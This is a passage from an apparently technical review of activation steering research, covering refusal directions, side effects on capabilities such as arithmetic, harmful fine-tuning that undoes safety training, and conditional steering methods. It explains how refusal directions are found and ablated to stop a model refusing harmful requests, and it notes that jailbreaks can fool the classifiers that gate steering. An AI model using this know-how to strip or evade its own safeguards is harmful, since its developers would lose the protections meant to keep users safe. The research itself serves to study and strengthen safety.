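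The cosine predicts the direction of the transfer to some extent. With the signs of both kept, its rank correlation with transfer averaged 0.290 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 across the models. To check that this wasn't chance, Raj recalculated the correlation for all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven behaviour labels. No other assignment gave as strong a correlation as the true one (p = 1/5,040, or 0.000198). But the cosine barely predicts the size of the transfer. Without the signs, the correlation was 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.598).

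The expansion for small edits can explain this combination. Steering with vector vᵢ changes behaviour j by about αgⱼ·vᵢ, where gⱼ is the slope of behaviour j with respect to the activation. Predicting this change from the cosine between the two steering vectors replaces gⱼ with vⱼ. But vⱼ describes how activations differ between examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't, whereas gⱼ depends on how the later layers use the activation. If vⱼ and gⱼ are only loosely aligned, the cosine will often predict the sign of the change correctly but not its size. Many of the transfers were also small, so noise would weaken any correlation.

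Depth mattered much more than the angle. The average size of the transfer was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths. Raj also chose the 42% depth most often for steering in three of the four models, because the intended effects were largest there. Steering seems to spill over more at layers where it works well.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that CAA vectors for behaviours other than refusal can weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards, depending on the behaviour. They attribute this to overlap between those vectors and the refusal subspace. Raj's signed correlation fits that account because it suggests that overlap gives some indication of which way a neighbouring behaviour will move, but it doesn't follow that a developer could use the angle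 between a vector and the refusal subspace to predict how large the danger is.

### Safety and usefulness in fine-tuning

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared safety with general usefulness. They studied fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further and can undo its safety training even when the new data are harmless. Several proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own subspace of the weights, so that a developer can protect that subspace while the model learns something new. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using three tests on weights and one on activations.

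They first subtracted the weights of each base model from those of the chat model trained from it. The difference, called the alignment update, includes the effects of safety training and everything else the model learned at that stage. In each weight matrix, they ranked the directions of this update from largest to smallest. They then fine-tuned the chat model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay within the top alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should contain much of the harmful update and little of the maths update.

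The share of an update that fell within the chosen directions grew steadily with the number of directions. It was about the same for maths and harmful answers, and for alignment directions and random ones. However, the model's behaviour did depend on which directions were chosen, as the table shows for the runs where the researchers kept half of them. GSM8K measures what the model gained from the maths data. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of answers to about 500 dangerous requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

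| Model | GSM8K, before → full update | Alignment half | Random half | Harmfulness, before → full update | Alignment half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
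| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The alignment half has a larger effect than the random half in both columns for every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, good or bad, and that safety is entangled with general learning.

The results support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the alignment directions amplify both harmfulness and maths performance, but not necessarily equally. In Llama 2 7B, the alignment half preserved 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, about twice the 25% preserved by the random half. For GSM8K, the figures are 60% and 50%. The alignment half's advantage is also larger for harmfulness than for maths in the two smaller Qwen models, but about equal in Llama 3.2 1B. This isn't good evidence of a safety subspace, because a difference of one point on GSM8K could easily be rounding or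 noise.

In the second test, the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, with one harmful example for every four maths problems. This raised Llama 2 7B's GSM8K score to 30% and its harmfulness to 3.08. They then tried to clean the combined update by deleting the part that lay along the top alignment directions. Usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Deleting alignment directions cost more usefulness than deleting random ones, for about the same reduction in harm. (The paper's table for this test carries the caption of the first one, for keeping directions and not deleting them, so the exact cost of deletion is hard to establish.)

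The third test dropped the assumption that the alignment update is the right place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the main directions of the useful, harmful and alignment updates, using nearly the same score as Sharma and colleagues. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap there, because safety training builds what harmful training destroys. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most.

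That could simply be because the useful and harmful updates both start from the same chat model and use the same training settings, whereas the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from much longer and more varied training. Two short updates from the same starting point may well be similar whatever data they use. However, this doesn't explain the result of a second version of the test, in which the researchers trained the base models on safe answers only. In that version, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update, even though the useful and harmful updates had the same starting point.

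The last test is the closest to steering, because it uses activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 competition maths problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model. They then compared the subspaces where the activations mainly lay, in layers 65% to 90% of the way through the model. Again, every pair overlapped more than expected by chance. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths problems, and in some models they overlapped less. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the result also held at every layer, and with harmless requests from a refusal dataset in place of the maths problems.

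This is evidence that the model's representations of a capability's inputs and harmful inputs overlap, but a direction could still separate them. Suppose that in the toy space both maths problems and harmful requests vary widely over the floor, and that the third number is 0 for every maths problem and 0.1 for every harmful request. The main directions of both sets lie in the floor, so the overlap is close to 1, but the third number still separates them perfectly. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing averages, which picks up this sort of difference. Ponkshe and colleagues also define the overlap score without subtracting the activations' mean, so any activity common to all prompts counts as overlap.

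Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with successful steering. They accept that a model can have directions, at particular layers, that strongly control refusal, but they deny that these directions form a stable subspace that holds only safety and survives further training. A steering vector doesn't need to survive further training, because a developer can compute a new one for each version of the model.

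The fine-tuning results therefore apply only partly to steering. The first two tests measure "usefulness" as the improvement from new maths training, so a loss of usefulness is a failure to learn, not damage to an existing ability. Ponkshe and colleagues measured existing ability with MMLU in the two smaller Qwen models, and the scores stayed at 61–62% and 64–65% however much of the update they kept or deleted. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues nearly halved Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by steering its refusal feature. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments link safety to learning, but they didn't reproduce this kind of damage.

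### Coding as a direction

An earlier experiment steered a capability directly instead of measuring angles. Van der Weij and colleagues wanted to remove coding skill from Llama 2 7B Chat, reasoning that developers might one day need to remove dangerous skills this way. They averaged the last-token activations over 5,000 samples of code and over 5,000 samples of ordinary text, and used the text average minus the code average as the steering vector. They then measured how often the model's top next-token prediction was correct on 500,000 tokens of code and 500,000 tokens of text.

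Accuracy on text fell, but less than accuracy on code, which suggests that coding overlaps only partly with the model's other abilities. At layer 15, a push that made the model lose 10% of its accuracy on code made it lose 3% on text, and a push that made it lose 40% on code made it lose 20% on text. The damage to code grew by a factor of four and the damage to text by nearly seven, so the push became less selective as it got stronger.

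The researchers also shuffled the entries of each vector, which keeps its length but scrambles its direction. At the layers where steering worked less well, the shuffled vectors were about as selective as the real ones. But at layer 15, the vector's direction contributed something beyond its length, which most of the capability experiments have not established.

They had expected a narrower skill to be easier to isolate, but steering against Python alone was no more selective than steering against code in general. One possibility they raise is that Python made up much of the code in Llama 2's training data, so the two vectors were nearly the same.

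The losses on text don't show how much of the coding direction is shared. The two datasets overlap, because programs contain English comments and the text may include code from programming forums. A model that has become worse at code should therefore do slightly worse on the text. The extra damage from stronger steering could also come from activations unlike those the model normally produces, rather than from shared ones.

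### Testing overlap with a capability

None of these experiments measures the overlap between a steered behaviour and a capability and tests whether that overlap causes the capability to fall. Sharma and colleagues and Raj edit activations, but they measure only behaviours. Ponkshe and colleagues compare harmful prompts with maths problems, but they don't edit anything in their activation test. Van der Weij and colleagues steer a capability but don't measure overlap.

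Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods. They could take a refusal vector that is known to lower GSM8K scores and estimate the subspace that the model uses for GSM8K problems. The estimate should use the gradients of the loss as well as the activations, because activations alone miss directions that the model uses but along which its activations rarely vary. They would need to repeat the estimate on a separate set of problems to avoid the trouble with Sharma and colleagues' planes. They could then split the vector into the parts inside and outside the subspace, and steer with each part separately, without rescaling it.

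If the inside part produced most of the arithmetic loss, and a random subspace that captured the same share of the vector's length produced less, that would be evidence that the overlap causes the damage. The developer could then use the outside part to measure how much refusal is left when arithmetic is preserved.

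## Can a different direction produce the behaviour without the damage?

If a refusal vector harms arithmetic, a developer can look for another vector that makes the model refuse without harming arithmetic. Finding one would rule out containment. Some researchers have counted the distinct directions that control a behaviour. Others have altered a steering vector to remove a particular side effect, so far with more success on side effects that affect safety than on lost capabilities.

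### How many directions does refusal have?

Wang and colleagues define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to control it reliably. Control requires that adding directions from the subspace produces the behaviour and that ablating the subspace stops it. If the steering dimensionality is t, control should improve as the subspace grows to t dimensions and then level off. An answer counts as a success only if it is also coherent, so an edit that stops refusals by producing gibberish fails.

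They measured this for two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. For safety refusal, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests, and for general refusal, activations on refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless question. They extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 comparisons of each kind, using three methods. K-means groups the activation differences and averages each group, so with one group it gives the usual steering vector. SVD finds the directions that account for most of the differences, and PCA does the same after subtracting the average difference.

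Safety refusal had a steering dimensionality of one in both models, meaning that one direction was enough to control it and extra dimensions added little. But several different directions could each do this, and there may be many. Each of the three methods found one in Qwen, and K-means and SVD each found one in Llama. PCA may have failed in Llama because it subtracts the usual steering vector before it starts.

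In Llama, adding directions from the five-dimensional K-means subspace for general refusal made the model refuse more, with little further gain beyond three dimensions. Ablating the same subspace hardly reduced refusals, even when the only reason to refuse was an instruction to turn down every request. Llama can presumably still refuse using directions outside that subspace. Ablating the safety-refusal subspace also did little to stop general refusals, so "refusal" may cover more than one behaviour.

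In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused, but ablating three or five dimensions also made its answers less coherent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subspace may be entangled with more general capabilities. Their evidence is weak, because they ran no capability benchmarks and report no results for ablating random subspaces of the same size. They also ablated each subspace throughout the middle third of the model. An edit that large could produce activations unlike those the model normally produces, which could explain the incoherence just as well.

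Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They started from a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it to meet three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

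Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for cones in which every direction meets these goals. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with no negative coefficients. If the basis is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for example, (0.6, 0, 0.8) is in the cone and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) is not. They found cones of more than one dimension in which every direction controls refusal. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because any one direction from such a cone could be enough by itself.

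Wollschläger and colleagues also show that two orthogonal directions can still affect each other. The layers after the edit aren't linear, so ablating one direction can change how strongly later layers represent the other. They therefore use a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected across layers. Several refusal directions pass, which makes containment less likely for refusal because arithmetic would have to depend on all of these separate mechanisms. Steering with each direction in turn and comparing the arithmetic scores would test this directly.

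### Different vectors, nearly the same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no test of a model's outputs can single out the true steering vector for a behaviour. Adding a steering vector v with a small strength α changes the model's output scores by roughly αJv, where J is a matrix giving the effect of a small change in each activation value on each score. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v in this approximation. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J, and if it contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

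However, exact equivalence doesn't help the developer. If adding v₀ changes no outputs, v + v₀ damages arithmetic as much as v does. She needs a vector that has the same effect as v on refusal but a different effect on arithmetic.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments suggest that vectors with this looser kind of equivalence are common. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and used classifiers to score the outputs. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also compared vectors from averaging with vectors from PCA. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.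 This second comparison is less convincing, because two vectors that both had little effect would also get similar scores.

Another of their tests made the added vector as long as the steering vector and measured how far it moved the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. In Qwen, the scores moved 85% to 105% as far as they had under the original steering, and in Llama, 54% to 84% as far. The added vectors are clearly not in the null space. They change the model's output considerably in ways the trait classifiers don't detect, and some of those changes could affect arithmetic.

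The same test gives little reason to believe in a large null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath read it as support for the null space because adding the vector changed the token scores 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacement both removes the steering vector's effect and adds the random vector's. If those effects are at right angles, we can combine them with Pythagoras's theorem. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector moved the scores by 43.7 and the added vector by 40.9, so replacement should move them by √(43.7² + 40.9²), or about 60. The measured value was 57.8, and the theorem also comes close for most of the other traits.

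Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of its size has a similar problem. In Llama, they found that activations varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They used 200 prompts, and with one activation per prompt they couldn't have found more than 199. They also measured where activations vary, which can differ from what later layers respond to, as the dormant directions in the toy example showed. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two match.

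Still, these experiments suggest that refusal has no single subspace. A researcher can compare requests or answers, keep the average difference or subtract it, and calculate a direction or optimise one. Each choice can lead to a different subspace, and several of these subspaces control refusal. An overlap score measures how much one of them overlaps with the arithmetic subspace, so two researchers could correctly report very different scores for the same model. A developer who finds a high overlap therefore has reason to try another vector. Only repeated failure to find a better one would begin to suggest containment.

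### Constrained ablation

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for better vectors in this way, but to protect a model's safety training instead of its capabilities. They worked with CAA vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, all of which can make a model easier to jailbreak. Removing the known refusal direction from the steering vector helped only a little, as we might expect if refusal has several directions. They therefore let an optimiser choose which direction to remove.

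If r is the chosen direction, with length 1, the new vector is

v* = v − (r·v)r, rescaled to the original length of v

The objective is to restore refusals of harmful requests. The optimiser searches for an r that makes the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered model to use words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The objective also rewards probabilities above the unsteered level.

One constraint preserves the trait by requiring that, on prompts that bring it out, the model's next-word probabilities stay close to those produced by the original steering vector. The other limits over-refusal by requiring that, on harmless requests that look dangerous, refusal words are no more likely than they are without steering.

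Each constraint has a penalty weight. At every step, the optimiser adjusts r to reduce the objective plus the weighted penalties. It then raises the weight of any constraint that r violates and lowers the weight of any that r satisfies, so nobody has to balance the three goals by hand. The method may not find the best possible r, but it takes only about 90 minutes on one GPU for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

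The table shows how often jailbreak attempts succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven attack scenarios. The last column gives the new vector's effect on the trait as a percentage of the original vector's effect, based on GPT-4o's ratings of open-ended answers.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation | Trait effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
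| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

Both Qwen models were safer than without steering, and Llama came within a point of its unsteered level. The improvement also carried over to attack types not used in the optimisation. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed low, at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

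Li and Kasneci suggest that the trait effect sometimes exceeds 100% because the harmful part of the vector had been weakening the trait before it was removed. Rescaling may be a simpler explanation. If the removed part contributed nothing to the trait, stretching the rest of the vector back to full length would strengthen the trait.

The removed directions were similar across traits but not identical, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. To test whether one correction could work for every trait, the researchers averaged the three directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5 7B. The original sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points, and removing the average direction cut the rise to 4.7 points. Removing a direction optimised for sycophancy lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A developer would therefore do best to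 repeat the search for each new vector.

### What did constrained ablation separate?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage to safety comes from a separable component of the steering vector, but their formula allows a much larger change than that suggests. Because they rescale the result, removing a suitable r can turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90° from it. In the toy example, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing (0, 0, 1) and rescaling gives (1, 0, 0), while removing (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to the first result. The method therefore searches half of all possible directions, and the trait constraint keeps it from moving too far from v.

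The experiment is therefore good evidence that another vector can produce the same trait without making the model easier to jailbreak, which is all a developer needs, but weak evidence that the original vector contained one identifiable harmful part.

Li and Kasneci also tested whether removing more dimensions would help. They optimised subspaces of one, two, four and eight dimensions using the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 7B. Removing one dimension lowered attack success to 6.8 points below the unsteered level and kept the full trait effect. Removing two lowered it by 8.7 points but more than halved the trait effect, and removing four or eight did no better than removing one on either measure. They infer that larger subspaces overlap with the intended behaviour.

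But the size of the subspace can't matter here. Removing a subspace from a single vector takes away only the vector's projection on that subspace, which lies along one direction, so removing that direction alone gives the same result. For example, the floor in the toy space has two dimensions, but removing it from v leaves (0, 0, 0.8), as removing (1, 0, 0) does. All four settings can reach the same set of vectors, so any differences in their results must come from how well the optimiser did. The comparison therefore can't establish how many dimensions the safety side effect occupies.

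In another experiment, the researchers dropped the constraints one at a time, using the corrigibility vector in Llama 3.1 8B. All the figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the trait score runs from 0 to 10.

| Vector | Attack success, points | Trait score | Over-refusal, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Both constraints | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Without the over-refusal constraint | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
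| Without the trait constraint | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Without either | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful component is separable but still "tightly entangled" with the steering effect and with appropriate refusal. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the second may not follow from the data. The objective rewards refusal words, so without constraints the optimiser can find a vector that makes the model refuse almost anything. This would happen even if the original vector's components were perfectly distinct. The experiment confirms that the constraints are necessary, but it provides little evidence about the original vector's structure.

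### The capability losses that remained

The new vectors protected safety but did not restore the capabilities that the original vectors damaged. The next table shows each model's unsteered score and the average change in percentage points across the three traits and both steering directions.

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | Original vector | Constrained ablation | MMLU, unsteered | Original vector | Constrained ablation |
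|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.9% | −5.1 | −5.7 | 65.0% | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | −1.8 | −0.8 | 73.0% | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.3% | −1.7 | −1.5 | 77.9% | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Llama lost most on arithmetic, where steering towards the three traits lowered its GSM8K score by 5.6 to 6.8 points with the original vectors and 6.2 to 7.2 with the new ones. The largest loss on any benchmark was on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where steering Qwen2.5 14B away from self-awareness lowered its score by 9.5 points with the original vector and 7.9 with the new one. Li and Kasneci present these results as a check that their correction does no further harm, and it mostly doesn't. But the results also mean that correcting for a vector's harm to safety did not remove its harm to capabilities.

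This result leaves open whether the trait can be separated from the capability loss, because neither the objective nor the constraints included arithmetic performance. But whatever lowers Llama's arithmetic score must be something the original and new vectors share. One candidate is their length, which the method keeps fixed, so any damage caused by the size of the edit would remain. Another is functional overlap between arithmetic and the part of the vector that produces the trait. A third is contamination, since the trait constraint preserves all the original vector's effects on the trait prompts, including any accidental changes in response style or length.

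The next step would be to add arithmetic performance as a third constraint in the same search. Finding a vector that kept both the trait and the GSM8K score would refute containment for that trait. Failing to find one would be harder to interpret, since the optimiser might have missed a good vector.

### Searching with capabilities in view

Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find a refusal direction, penalising any change in the model's answers to harmless requests when they ablated it. They compared this direction with the usual one, the difference between average activations, on TruthfulQA, where Arditi and colleagues had seen the clearest losses.

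| Model | Unsteered | Usual direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised direction did less damage than the usual one in all seven models, reducing the average loss from 5.6 points to 3.1, and it stopped refusals about as well. So at least part of the loss came from the choice of vector rather than the change in behaviour.

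This is encouraging, but TruthfulQA is an unusual capability test. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a model that has stopped refusing might also stop correcting false premises. The remaining 3.1 points could then be a direct result of the change in refusal. The experiment also removed refusal, whereas O'Brien and colleagues saw arithmetic performance collapse when they amplified it. Finally, the penalty involves a trade-off between limiting side effects and stopping refusals, and the balance depends on how heavily the researchers weight it.

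A method from October 2026 sets an explicit budget for disruption. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, edit neurons, which are the numbers an MLP computes internally before adding its output to the residual stream. They multiply each neuron's value by its own factor:

factor for neuron j = 1 + c · gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ)

Here gⱼ estimates how much the target behaviour would increase if the neuron were strengthened, and Fⱼ estimates how much changing the neuron would disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text. Fⱼ is the curvature of the KL divergence, the second-order term in the expansion for small edits. The constant λ prevents extreme changes to neurons with a tiny Fⱼ, and c sets the overall strength so that the estimated disturbance stays within the budget.

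Suppose two neurons promote refusal equally, but changing one disturbs ordinary text four times as much as changing the other. If we ignore λ, the formula changes the less disruptive neuron four times as much as the other. For the same total disturbance, this produces 25% more refusal than changing both equally.

Wu and colleagues measured capability as the average of MMLU, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. In Qwen3 4B, their method cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15.50% to 1.75% and lowered average capability by 1.11 points. It reduced toxic continuations from 19.17% to 1.00% without lowering capability. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it reduced hallucinations on TruthfulQA from 17.75% to 0.75% and lowered capability by 0.06 points. An earlier neuron-scaling method reduced hallucinations to 0.25% but lowered capability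 by 17.42 points.

To test the budget's contribution, they also selected neurons by gⱼ alone and scaled them all by the same factor. At similar safety in Llama 3 8B, this version lost 8.56 points and the full method lost 3.56. The comparison changes two things at once, since the simpler version ignores disruption and doesn't give each neuron its own factor. But accounting for disruption and using individual factors both follow from the idea of concentrating the disturbance where it helps most.

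These results are probably somewhat too favourable. For each method, Wu and colleagues report the setting with the lowest rate of unwanted behaviour, and they took both the steering examples and the test questions for hallucination from TruthfulQA. The safety version also makes refusal phrases more likely, but none of the three capability tests measures over-refusal. The tests also leave out GSM8K, where Raj found a large average loss even when losses on three other benchmarks were kept small. However, a budget based on ordinary text may protect more than one based on multiple-choice scores.

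Unlike a steering vector, the method multiplies existing values, as Yeo and colleagues' edits to SAE features do, so it changes little when the relevant neurons are nearly inactive. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving unrelated inputs almost unchanged rather than from finding directions that capabilities don't use.

Where the edit is applied can matter as much in SAE steering. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares steering along selected paths of features with a simpler baseline. When steering only the last token of the prompt, the two methods had similar MMLU scores, and the selected paths did better on GSM8K. When steering every token, the baseline's MMLU scores collapsed at its best settings and the model produced fragments of web addresses, while steering along the selected paths preserved most of the model's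 ability. A better choice of features seems to matter more when the edit is more disruptive.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) makes a stronger case that the edit causes the damage. The study used SAE features to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards various styles. In the smaller model, MMLU accuracy stayed within 5 to 10 points of the baseline for styles that suit exam questions, such as concise or diplomatic, but fell much further for emotional and creative styles. Based partly on a comparison with simple prompting, the paper attributes the damage mainly to the way steering changes activations rather than to the styles themselves. If that is right, a better direction can remove only some of the damage. But the success of prompting, like that of O'Brien and colleagues' system prompt, doesn't show that a harmless vector exists.

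Fine-tuning offers a more direct way to define what to protect. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that calculates the gradient of the loss on each of several small datasets, which cover abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. The method treats the span of these gradients as a general-capability subspace and removes the part of each safety update that lies within it. It recalculates the subspace during training because the relevant directions can shift as the weights change.

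A developer could try the same projection on a steering vector, leaving the weights fixed, but it would protect less than its name suggests. A few gradients cover only a few dimensions, and removing them from the vector cancels the slope term in the expansion without limiting the curvature. If most of the damage is quadratic, as the moral-judgement and MMLU curves suggest, the developer would also need to estimate the curvature, as Wu and colleagues do for neurons.

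## Can steering be confined to the inputs that need it?

A developer who can't find a refusal vector that leaves arithmetic intact can still limit steering to dangerous requests, provided they can be distinguished from arithmetic problems. The model then does arithmetic exactly as it did before, because the vector is absent. Since this works even if refusal and arithmetic use identical directions, the success of conditional steering doesn't show whether they share a subspace.

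For the same reason, good benchmark scores from a conditional method are not evidence against containment. Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations for harmful prompts and maths problems overlap, but this is not evidence against conditional steering, because one additional direction can be enough to distinguish the two.

### A switch in front of the vector

Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. In outline, it has four steps:

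1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and extract a condition vector, a direction along which the two groups' activations differ.
2. Search for the threshold that best separates the groups.
3. For each new prompt, compute the cosine between its activation and the condition vector.
4. If the cosine is on the harmful side of the threshold, add the refusal vector. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

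In the toy space, suppose the condition vector is (0, 0, 1) and the threshold is 0.5. A harmful request at (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.8 with the condition vector, so steering adds the refusal vector. An arithmetic problem at (1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0, so the model runs unsteered. The refusal vector can point in any direction, including along (1, 0, 0).

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues used a separate classifier to decide when to steer Phi-3 Mini. The classifier was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from the WildGuard team, trained to recognise unsafe prompts. Phi-3 Mini ran without the autoencoder on prompts the classifier labelled safe, and with Feature 22373 clamped to 12 on prompts it labelled unsafe.

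| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steered | 58.33% | 6.03% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| Always steered | 96.02% | 68.36% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |
| Steered if flagged | 85.90% | 9.10% | 22.00% | 66.19% | 65.65% | 84.69% |

With conditional steering, the model refuses unsafe WildGuard prompts 77 percentage points more often than safe ones, compared with 52 points without steering and 28 with constant steering. Conditional steering keeps 28 of the 38 points of extra refusal, and O'Brien and colleagues attribute the missing 10 points to unsafe prompts that the classifier missed.

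Nearly all the capability loss disappears. The remaining 2.6-point fall on MMLU is about 8% of the loss under constant steering, which would make sense if the classifier flagged about 8% of the questions. The GSM8K score rises by two points, but skipping an edit can't make a model better at arithmetic, so the rise is probably noise. The fall on MMLU is less likely to be noise because MMLU has about 14,000 questions.

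The WildGuard results probably overstate how well the method works, because the same group created the classifier and the test prompts, and O'Brien and colleagues used the same classifier to judge whether the model had refused. They also point out that jailbreaks can fool such classifiers, which would leave the attacker with an unsteered model.

### An edit that vanishes on harmless activations

A switch has to be either on or off. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace it with a matrix that calculates a separate steering vector for each activation:

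h′ = h + λΔh

The strength λ is the same for every prompt. The matrix Δ has to satisfy ΔH_b = 0, where the columns of H_b are activations from harmless prompts, so that those prompts receive no edit. It also has to map a harmful activation h_m to a vector close to the refusal vector r.

Suppose the harmless activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the harmful one is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and r is (1, 0, 0). This is a difficult choice of r, because it lies entirely in the floor, where the harmless activations are. Multiplying a matrix by (1, 0, 0) gives its first column, and multiplying it by (0, 1, 0) gives its second. Both products must be zero, so both columns are zero. Only the third column is left. Multiplying the matrix by the harmful activation gives 0.8 times that column, which must equal r, so the column is (1.25, 0, 0) and the matrix is

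Δ = [0 0 1.25; 0 0 0; 0 0 0]

with semicolons between rows. For any activation (a, b, c), it gives (1.25c, 0, 0). The harmful request receives exactly r, and with λ = 1 it moves from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (1.6, 0, 0.8). Every activation in the floor has c = 0 and doesn't move. An arithmetic problem is safe even though r points in a direction that arithmetic may depend on.

AlphaSteer recognises harmful requests by the third number alone. The null space of the harmless activations is the set of directions in which they have no component, which here is the vertical line through the origin. AlphaSteer first projects each activation onto this null space, which removes everything it shares with harmless prompts, and then turns what is left into a refusal vector. The null-space constraint limits which part of an activation Δ can use, but not which vector it can add.

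### Where leakage comes from

Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, and with more prompts than dimensions, the activations will usually vary in every direction, if only from noise. The exact null space would then contain only the zero vector, so Δ would have to be zero too.

They therefore approximate the null space using the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ, which are directions at right angles to each other. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the harmless activations along it. They treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as the null space. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an activation's components along the other 1,638 directions have no effect on the edit. They then use 2,000 harmful prompts to fit Δ by regression, with a penalty on large entries, so that it maps each harmful activation as closely as possible to r.

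Steering leaks onto a harmless prompt if part of the prompt's activation lies outside the protected directions, and the amount depends on how large that part is compared with the same part for harmful prompts. In the toy space, a harmless prompt at (1, 0, 0.1) receives an eighth of the refusal vector r, because its third number is an eighth of the harmful prompt's. If the harmful prompt's third number were only 0.2, Δ would need an entry of 5 instead of 1.25, and the same harmless prompt would receive half of r.

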